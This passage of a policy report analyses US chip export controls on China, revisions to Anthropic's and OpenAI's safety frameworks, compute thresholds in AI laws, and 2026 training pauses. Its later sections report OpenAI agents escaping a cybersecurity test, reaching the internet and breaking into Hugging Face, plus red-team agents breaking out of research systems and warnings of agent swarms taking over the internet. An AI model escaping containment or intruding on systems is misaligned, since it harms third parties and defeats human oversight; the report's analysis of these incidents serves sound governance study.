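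The post on renting estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million more through American cloud providers. The lower bound would add two-thirds to what they own, while the upper bound would be nine times what they own and would mean that the controls on chip sales have had little effect on the computing power available to them. The upper bound is the most that is possible and is probably well above the true figure, but nobody outside the cloud companies knows by how much. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in opposing the rule, but his complaint would be odd if Chinese companies rented very little.

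### Doing more with weaker chips

Software can offset export controls on chips. In November 2024, Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, then the largest open mixture-of-experts model, and stated in the documentation that it had trained the model on H20s. Gupta and colleagues examined the code to see how. A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its parts for each piece of text, so it needs less computation. Tencent also stored many numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 and split the model across many chips that exchanged data directly. The H20 had one advantage over the common version of the H100, with 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 80.

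Gupta and colleagues conclude that hardware-based controls are futile, but their evidence shows only that Tencent could train a good model on permitted chips. They compared Hunyuan-Large with other open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and not with the best closed ones. American developers can also use the same techniques on better chips. If a new method doubles what every chip can do, a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power still has a tenth, but it can train models that were previously out of its reach. Better software therefore undermines a control meant to keep China below a fixed level of capability much more than one meant to preserve an American lead.

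Jin and colleagues looked for a broader shift towards open AI, in which developers publish their models for others to download and adapt. They hypothesized that such models become more valuable when access to foreign chips and services is uncertain. They counted forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes to modify.

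Around these events, forks of projects related to large language models rose by 0.143 per project per week in the series associated with China and by 0.012 in the American series. The difference was greatest around the export controls. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model projects with other software, so a general increase in Chinese programming shouldn't explain the result.

The weak point is how they assigned forks to countries. GitHub's records did not give them each developer's location, so they used the time of day, counting any fork up to and including hour 17 as Chinese and any later one as American. The Chinese series therefore covers 18 of the 24 hours. If the clock is universal time, as in GitHub's public records, those hours include the whole European working day and the American morning. A worldwide surge spread evenly over the day would raise the Chinese series three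 times as much as the American one. The actual ratio is about 12, so an even surge alone cannot explain the gap, but a surge among European and Indian developers might explain much of it.

Timing is another difficulty. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, less than five weeks after that month's controls, and a popular new model would attract copies regardless of US policy. Jin and colleagues rightly describe the pattern as only an association.

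They also report that Chinese research turned towards efficiency after October 2022, including methods for compressing models and running them on small devices. However, they measured the difference between the numbers of Chinese and American efficiency papers, not the share of each country's research that concerned efficiency. Chinese AI research was growing quickly in any case, which could widen that difference without any change in priorities. For example, suppose each country publishes 1,000 AI papers, and one-tenth concern efficiency. If China's total grows to 2,000 and America's to 1,500, China gains a lead of 50 efficiency papers even though the share in each country is still one-tenth.

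Open models could still help China offset export controls in a way that chip figures don't measure. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers refer to Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. If developers around the world improve a Chinese model, its original developer can learn from work done on chips that China could not buy.

### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI's estimate of three to four years is for the lag in chips. The lag in models may be much shorter, because Chinese developers train on Nvidia hardware that they bought before a rule took effect, rented or obtained illegally. They can also use more chips, train for longer and copy published methods. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese chips now lead in number, but developers still prefer Nvidia's for training the most advanced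 models.

Benchmark results are a poor guide to the current lag. The 2025 Stanford AI Index, which Jin and colleagues cite, found that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk from 8 per cent to 1.7 per cent on some tests. Those results are old for this field, and they compare open models with closed ones, not countries. Converting a gap in scores into months also requires knowing how fast the leaders are improving. A model ten points behind is five months behind if the best score rises by two points a month, but ten months behind if it rises by one.

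Even a precise figure for how far Chinese models currently trail would not measure the effect of the controls, because the lag also depends on talent, money and access to American research. If the lag were six months, it might have been one month without the controls, or still six.

### A rival built or time bought

China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. It began its most ambitious programme in 2014 and 2015, with about $150 billion of public money and a target of supplying 70 per cent of its chips by the end of 2025, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. It reached only about 30 per cent. Chinese companies had been reluctant to buy domestic chips because foreign ones were better.

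CSIS argues that the controls led Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers, which decades of official pressure had failed to do, because companies that fear losing foreign supply have their own reason to buy Chinese. Its best evidence is the home market share of Chinese chipmaking equipment suppliers, which rose from 10 to 15 per cent before the controls tightened to 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. They beat the official target of 30 per cent, while the chip industry as a whole missed its own target by a wide margin. Something other than the government's general plan therefore seems to have helped the equipment makers, and the controls are an obvious candidate.

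Some of CSIS's other evidence is weaker. CSIS says Chinese chip output fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022 after the US imposed the controls, but they were in force for less than three months of that year. It also cites China's rapid growth in older types of chip, which the controls mostly did not restrict. Capacity for those chips had been growing since 2014, so much of the increase is probably due to the earlier programme.

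After Washington approved H200 sales to China, Beijing held the chips back, so American controls were not the only thing keeping Nvidia out. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong outnumber all the accelerators that Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026, and each is probably more powerful than a Huawei accelerator. Part of China's shortage in 2026 was therefore the Chinese government's choice, not an effect of the American controls still in force.

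One explanation is that the controls changed Beijing's thinking. Beijing had tolerated Nvidia's dominance until 2022, but after Washington showed that it could cut off supply, relying on Nvidia no longer seemed safe, even when its chips were available. On this account, the controls also caused the shortage that Beijing chose. The alternative is that Beijing always meant to replace Nvidia and waited until Huawei was good enough. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expects China to pursue self-sufficiency whether or not Nvidia can sell there. Both explanations could be partly right if the controls led China to make a decision several years earlier than it otherwise would have.

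Huang says the policy has "already largely backfired". A lasting backfire requires a reinforcing loop, in which better software makes Huawei's chips more useful, which brings in orders that pay for the next design. There are signs of this loop. DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's processors and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

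But if the controls are backfiring because Chinese chipmakers are learning, costs should fall and investment should continue after the shortage ends. The shortage has not yet ended, and the price of Huawei's 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20 per cent. This looks more like an industry responding to a shortage than one that no longer needs protection. If Huawei could already compete with the H200 on equal terms, Beijing would have much less reason to keep the H200 out.

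Epoch AI's figures support the view that the controls delayed China's progress. It estimates that China has less computing power than it would have had without the controls, and that it is likely to lag in chips until at least 2030. CSIS concedes that the controls slowed the deployment of large AI models in the short run, but suspects that any advantage will be temporary. Even a temporary shortage can add up to a large total loss, as the supply model showed. China's falling share of the world's computing power is weaker evidence, because American companies' enormous spending on data centres would have reduced that share anyway.

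The two views are compatible because they concern different stocks, the computing power China has now and its capacity to make chips later. The controls can reduce the first while increasing the second. Which matters more depends largely on whether the decisive period in AI comes before 2030. If Beijing allowed unrestricted imports while Washington kept Nvidia's H200 on sale, Chinese companies' purchases would be the clearest test of whether China has built a true rival. If they kept buying Huawei's chips for training as well as for running models, the new capacity would no longer depend on the shortage that helped create it.

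## Safety pledges and AI laws under competitive pressure

Unlike export controls, which restrict people in another country, an AI company's pledge to hold back its models restricts the company itself, and a domestic AI law restricts companies at home. Competition can still put pressure on these rules, and the people who wrote them can change them. Anthropic, OpenAI and the EU have all revised their rules since 2025. Whether those revisions are examples of policy resistance depends on why they made them.

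### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which require stricter security and testing for more dangerous models. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the requirements for the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

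To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic's 2023 policy was not to treat its own models as safer just because less careful companies' models were already dangerous. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic also planned to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

By May 2025, the exception was wider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required the company to pause training if security was inadequate. But a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

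Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, made this reasoning the basis of the whole policy. It separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
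| Promise to pause or delay if safeguards are inadequate | Yes | Yes | Only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Effect of rivals' weaker safeguards | None, except in an extreme emergency | May justify lower safeguards | Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone |

Both situations involve "highly capable" models, which could make AI progress twice as fast as it was from 2018 to 2024. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

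Neither promise applies to a close race in which one rival is careless, which is when the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not restore the promise. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

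### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. One is that tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

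Another reason is that American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth, while Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as AI reached the thresholds. Finally, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

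A collective action problem underlies these reasons. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, it will lose its ability to do safety research and careless developers will set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The case for continuing rather than pausing is stronger for misuse than for sabotage by an AI system. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so one company's pause does little once a careless rival has released a comparable model. Accidents inside companies are different because each company adds to the total risk. If five companies each had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 9.6 per cent. A pause by one would lower it to about 7.8 per cent, provided that the others did not speed up in response. Version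 3.0 nevertheless treats the industry-wide standards for both dangers as recommendations.

### Eroding goals or a reasoned revision

Eroding goals, the trap of lowering a standard to match poor performance, fits some of Anthropic's earlier revisions better than version 3.0. Anthropic once completed its safety evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter interval led to rushed tests. This explanation is more believable because excusing a three-day delay didn't require doubling the interval. But the revision also made the rule easier to meet.

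Something similar happened in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards for the first time and removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that this level's security had to withstand. It argued that the dangers at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, not from employees stealing the model. That may be right, but outsiders have good reason to be suspicious when a company changes a standard just as it has to meet it.

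Anthropic had no comparable failure to excuse when it changed its policy in February 2026. It reports that it had put the third level of safeguards in place at reasonable cost, had improved them since, and had not yet reached the higher levels. It also chose not to define those levels in a way that would make them easy to meet. It kept the demanding standard as a recommendation to the industry but changed what it promises to do if it falls short. It used to promise a pause, but in a close race it now promises mainly to publish the gap and argue for regulation.

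In Meadows' terms, the balancing loop keeps its goal, but its corrective response is weaker. Weakening the response is less deceptive than quietly lowering the goal, although both could have the same effect on a dangerous model.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. They have a reasonable case. The 2023 policy allowed for revisions, but Anthropic expected most of them to be incremental, and it calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite. A company can break a promise for good reasons, so the revision could be both reasoned and a breach of trust.

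Some of the original policy's effect survives. To meet its own requirements, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons, and it promises to maintain or improve them. Version 3.0 adds a public risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. An April revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also says it will try not to lower its new safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This commitment directly addresses the problem of eroding goals, but Anthropic itself is responsible for enforcing it.

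Competition, or the expectation of it, explains the change better than a new view of the danger does. If Anthropic had simply decided that AI was less dangerous than it had thought, it would have no reason to keep its promise to delay if it is well ahead.

Competition would exist without the pledge, though, so Anthropic's weakening of its policy is compensating feedback only if the pledge itself caused the pressure that led to it, for example by delaying a model and allowing a rival to win customers. Internal records of such delays and losses would support this account, as would a decision to restore the promise once rivals had adopted equally strict safeguards. Ordinary lobbying explains little here because Anthropic wrote the rule itself, although its investors may have pressed for the change.

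### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made an explicit exception for rivals in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. In announcing the new version, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to do four things:

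- Confirm that the risks had actually changed.
- Acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- Conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- Keep its own safeguards more protective, presumably than the rival's.

These conditions are more specific than Anthropic's footnote, but they still make a company's standard depend partly on its least careful rival. Suppose two companies have such clauses and safeguards that score 10 on some scale, and a third company releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 4. Both careful companies could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the third. The condition on overall risk might stop them, but each company would assess only its own change, and two increases in risk that each look small could add up to a large one.

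Fortune (2025) reports criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. The Decoder notes that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Eroding goals would produce this pattern, with rules loosening after performance weakens. However, the clause concerns what rivals release, not how long OpenAI spends on testing, so the order of events only suggests eroding goals.

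OpenAI tightened its standards in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes new controls after an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The controls include a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework and planned tougher safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company applied its highest cybersecurity risk level to a model for the first time in September, which triggered stronger safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers models in research and internal use as well as those released to the public.

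OpenAI tightened its rules while competition remained intense, which would not happen in a loop that only eroded standards. It apparently did so because an incident had made the danger visible and its own model had become more capable.

Because OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any use of the clause, outsiders can fairly easily check whether a rival's release came first and whether OpenAI restores its requirements once the rival improves its safeguards. If OpenAI lowers its requirements before any such release, or keeps them low after the rival improves, that would suggest it wanted weaker rules anyway. If it cites new evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary, and applies the change regardless of what its rivals do, it has more likely changed its mind.

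### A fixed number in a changing field

Laws can also weaken without anyone changing them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. The model's developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

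A common approximation for the training computation of a language model is six times the number of parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds.

Developers can achieve similar abilities while staying below the compute thresholds through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose a large model with 1 trillion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens of examples. At roughly two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the examples, takes another 1.8 × 10^24. Even if regulators count both steps, the total of 3.8 × 10^24 is well below either threshold, although the small model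 may have gained much of the large one's skill.

Computation used when a model answers a question, known as inference, has a similar effect. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or have it produce a hundred answers and choose the best. Either can make the model much more capable at difficult tasks without adding to the computation used in training.

Training a model to a given ability also takes less computation as methods improve. If the amount halves every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today (California's threshold) will take 10^25 (the EU's threshold) in about 3.3 years.

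The largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, according to figures Kolt and colleagues cite, and at that rate they cross the tenfold gap between the two thresholds in about a year and a half. A fixed threshold therefore covers more of the largest models over time, but it misses small models that can do what the largest did a few years earlier.

None of this requires a developer to evade the law. Companies have reason to distil models and train them more cheaply even where no threshold exists, because it saves money. The threshold is becoming less meaningful through ordinary technical progress, which is not compensating feedback.

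If developers were beating the rules, models would cluster just below the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, with few just above, and this pattern would not have existed before the laws. Developers might also switch to distillation as they approached a threshold, even when it saved them little money. Checking for either sign requires reliable figures for training computation, which developers often keep secret. Persuading officials to raise the threshold would be lobbying rather than rule beating, and the evidence would be in the legislative record.

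Lawmakers anticipated part of the problem. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold and can designate models below it as systemic risks. SB 53 provides for an annual review of its definitions. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models distilled from larger ones. If officials use these powers quickly enough, they can keep the thresholds up to date with the technology.

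### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and education, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

The effects of the 16- and 12-month delays may outlast the delays themselves. The Act generally applies to a high-risk system on the market before the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. A later date therefore adds to the stock of older systems exempt from the duties, and some could remain in use for years.

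Companies had lobbied for a delay, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. There was also a practical reason for a delay. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply, and without that guidance a company may spend a lot of money on the wrong measures.

The Omnibus also added bans, starting in December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. A legislature simply giving in to industry would have had little reason to add them, although they probably cost most companies very little.

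If companies lobbied because the Act's duties were approaching, and their lobbying delayed those duties, then the lobbying was compensating feedback, a response to the Act that weakened it. But companies that oppose all regulation would have lobbied anyway. Lobbying caused by the Act should be strongest among companies with the highest compliance costs, grow as the deadline approaches, and concentrate on the most expensive duties. General lobbying would be steadier and would include companies that the Act hardly affects.

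The new dates make the official reason for the postponement easier to test. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the duties begin on time, the postponement will look like a reasoned correction. If companies win another delay after the standards are ready, policy resistance will be the better explanation.

### Washington and the states

In the United States, much of the conflict is over who may write the rules. Federal politicians have tried to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. The order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect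 depends on judges, Congress and how much it intimidates state lawmakers.

Supporters of pre-emption complain about the cost of obeying fifty different sets of rules. If that complaint explains the federal response, then the many state bills provoked it, and the response is compensating feedback. The response could also come from a belief, older than the bills, that any regulation would help China win an AI race.

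The content of a federal replacement would help separate these motives. If the problem is inconsistency, a single national law with duties as strong as California's should satisfy the critics. If they would still prefer no law, they object to the duties themselves. The threat of pre-emption could also weaken state laws without a court case. Researchers could look for this by comparing bills from before and after the December order, especially in states that depend heavily on the funding at risk.

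When the federal government wants light regulation, state lawmakers fill the gap with their own laws. From the federal government's perspective, the states are resisting its policy. Whether an analyst treats a side's action as policy or resistance depends on whose goal the analyst starts from.

### New laws and requests for binding rules

States have kept legislating despite the pressure. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and the act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers took up their own bill, SB 315, and California added more AI laws in September 2026.

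These laws are evidence against the idea that the system cancels every attempt at regulation, but their number does not measure their strength. New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, before the state adopted SB 53. Lawmakers may have settled for weaker laws because they could not pass stronger ones, or because they came to believe stronger ones would do harm. If the first explanation is right, they will probably try to strengthen the laws once the opposition weakens.

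Company pledges helped to shape these laws. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that California, New York and the EU have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, also describes company frameworks as a foundation for this regulation in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A pledge can therefore have a lasting effect through the laws it inspires, even if the company later weakens the pledge. However, SB 53 does not replace Anthropic's promise to pause, because it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but leaves most of the content to them.

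This may create a compensating feedback of its own, because ambitious promises become riskier to make once a state can punish a company for breaking the ones it publishes. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, less than two months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy. The timing is weak evidence, since Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with the law and gives other reasons for the revision. A better test would compare developers just above and just below the law's $500 million revenue limit. If the law discourages ambitious promises, companies above the limit should have weakened theirs more than those below it, starting around the time the law passed.

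Some developers have also asked governments to bind them. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is for third parties to judge every leading developer's safety case, and it wants countries to harmonise their rules. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules. The collective action argument predicts such requests, because a company that fears falling behind if it acts alone should welcome a rule that also binds its rivals.

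They could also be self-interested. A national law might override stricter state laws, and a company with a large legal department can handle heavy paperwork more easily than a small competitor can. The best evidence of sincerity would be support for a specific bill that has penalties, applies to the company's own most profitable models and does not weaken existing state duties. There is a further check for Anthropic, because a law that made its competitors adopt strong safeguards would remove its main reason for dropping the unconditional promise to pause.

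## Disclosure, pauses, company goals and the belief in a race

In 2026, besides asking governments for rules, OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their own work and let outsiders examine it more closely. These two steps, along with new company structures and arguments against the AI race, are the nearest thing to a trial of Meadows' list from rank 7 upwards. The ranks given to them here are this report's own.

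### Calls to slow the loop

AI companies increasingly use their current models to build the next ones, so better models lead to faster progress. The extreme form of this reinforcing loop is recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Slowing the loop is an intervention at rank 7 on Meadows' list.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). They were asking for the means to slow down, not for an immediate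 slowdown. In its statement of support, OpenAI was just as conditional, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

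The incident was one of two reasons that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave for slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed three steps:

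- Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two spent making models safe could greatly reduce the risk.

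### What stopped, and for how long

| When | Company | What it held back | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | Its Mythos model | The hold ended in June |
| Two weeks in summer 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it planned to release | Smaller runs resumed first |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Both resumed, with no internet access during training |
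| November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, for its next frontier model | Smaller research projects and product releases |

The summer pause was partial. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold after the two weeks ended, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and *Path to Astra* gives 28 August as the restart date. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

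OpenAI's autumn pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how the company tasked teams of AI agents with breaking out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, but announced the restart only on 23 October, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* shows. For three weeks, outsiders could have believed the pause was still in force.

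These pauses fit rank 8 better than rank 7. After an incident revealed weak containment, OpenAI stopped training, made repairs and started again, which is how a balancing loop should work. In Meadows' comparison with driving, the repairs are like fixing a car's brakes. They make later training safer, but they don't change how quickly models improve once training resumes.

Anthropic's delay is closer to a change in speed. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. If they stay in their new jobs, fewer people will be making models more capable after January too.

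A much smaller measure fits rank 7 best. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable models. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

A fixed wait slows a fast loop more than a slow one, so the rule would have its greatest effect when progress was fastest. If a company needs 120 days to turn one model into the next, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 134 days and reduces the number of cycles a year by about 10 per cent. A 75-day wait reduces it by 38 per cent. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same waits would reduce the number by 32 and 71 per cent. These figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. Safety and security research is also exempt, and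 Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

The delays are short by Amodei's own standard. Six weeks is 6 to 12 per cent of the year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks even two years would be too little. He expects it to take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, far longer than the US lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be needed. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

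### Whether rivals filled the gap

Rivals kept launching models during the pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. Neither company could have built its model in response to a pause that was only days old, so the launches are evidence that competition continued but not that a pause made anyone speed up.

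Anthropic also kept launching models, releasing new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. A delay at the start of production affects what a company can sell many months later. If Anthropic's delay runs past January, customers may notice the effects only in the second half of 2027, according to the longer Chinese edition of the same news article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

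Compensating feedback would mean rivals bringing forward their training runs or winning customers because of the delay. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, gives a hint of the second, reporting that the pledges worried some start-ups. If those start-ups moved to a developer that had made no such pledge, their payments would help it train its next model. But worried customers may not switch, and a start-up that depends on the best available model may have no better alternative.

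Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's smaller research projects will make up for part of the delay, though far from all of it. If they recovered two of the six weeks, the offset share would be one-third before any rival responded.

Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of how much the delay harmed the company. The shares rose on the day Amodei announced it, but they had been listed for only 11 days, index funds were about to buy them, and a broker had just recommended them. Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster, but they may still have expected it to do some harm.

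Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain if all of them slowed down but loses if it slows down alone. On that account, no company would pause first, yet both OpenAI and Anthropic did. One reason may be that the danger in these cases fell partly on the company itself, since a developer whose agents break into other companies faces lawsuits, investigations and lost trust whatever its rivals do.

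A delay of a few weeks is also easier for a company to accept than a delay of a year. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September. OpenAI had just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because its newest model was using so much computing power. A company that cannot serve all its customers loses less by delaying a new model than a company with idle data centres does.

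In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler also noted that the comparison is flawed because AI companies had no formal agreement. Writing one is difficult because competition authorities could treat it as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News. A shared limit at rank 7 may therefore first require a change of rules at rank 5.

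There is good evidence at rank 7 that a leading developer can stop important work for days or weeks and survive. The evidence on whether such stops slow AI progress over several years is weak, because the longest stop had not ended by early December.

### Opening companies to outsiders

The most systematic measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A Stanford-led team scores AI developers on 100 questions about their data, computing power, models and the effects of their products. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

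The fall is partly due to a change in what the researchers measured. They introduced new questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. If ten companies average 58 and five new ones average 20, the overall average drops to about 45 even if no company discloses less than before. The earlier rise is also uncertain, because in 2024 the researchers, who had previously gathered the information themselves, began asking companies to submit it. The index is a better measure of differences between companies than of changes in the industry over time.

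It also measures only the flow of information. Disclosure supports Meadows' ranking only if it changes what companies do. A developer could publish everything about a dangerous model and release it anyway, or improve its safety practices while keeping them secret.

The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence. After outsiders learned what had happened, Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, cited it as a reason to slow down. Amodei wrote that every leading AI company should act as if the incident had been its own, and linked to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Without such disclosure, Anthropic would have known much less about what to guard against. But Anthropic had found similar, less severe incidents in its own tests, so it might have tightened its security anyway.

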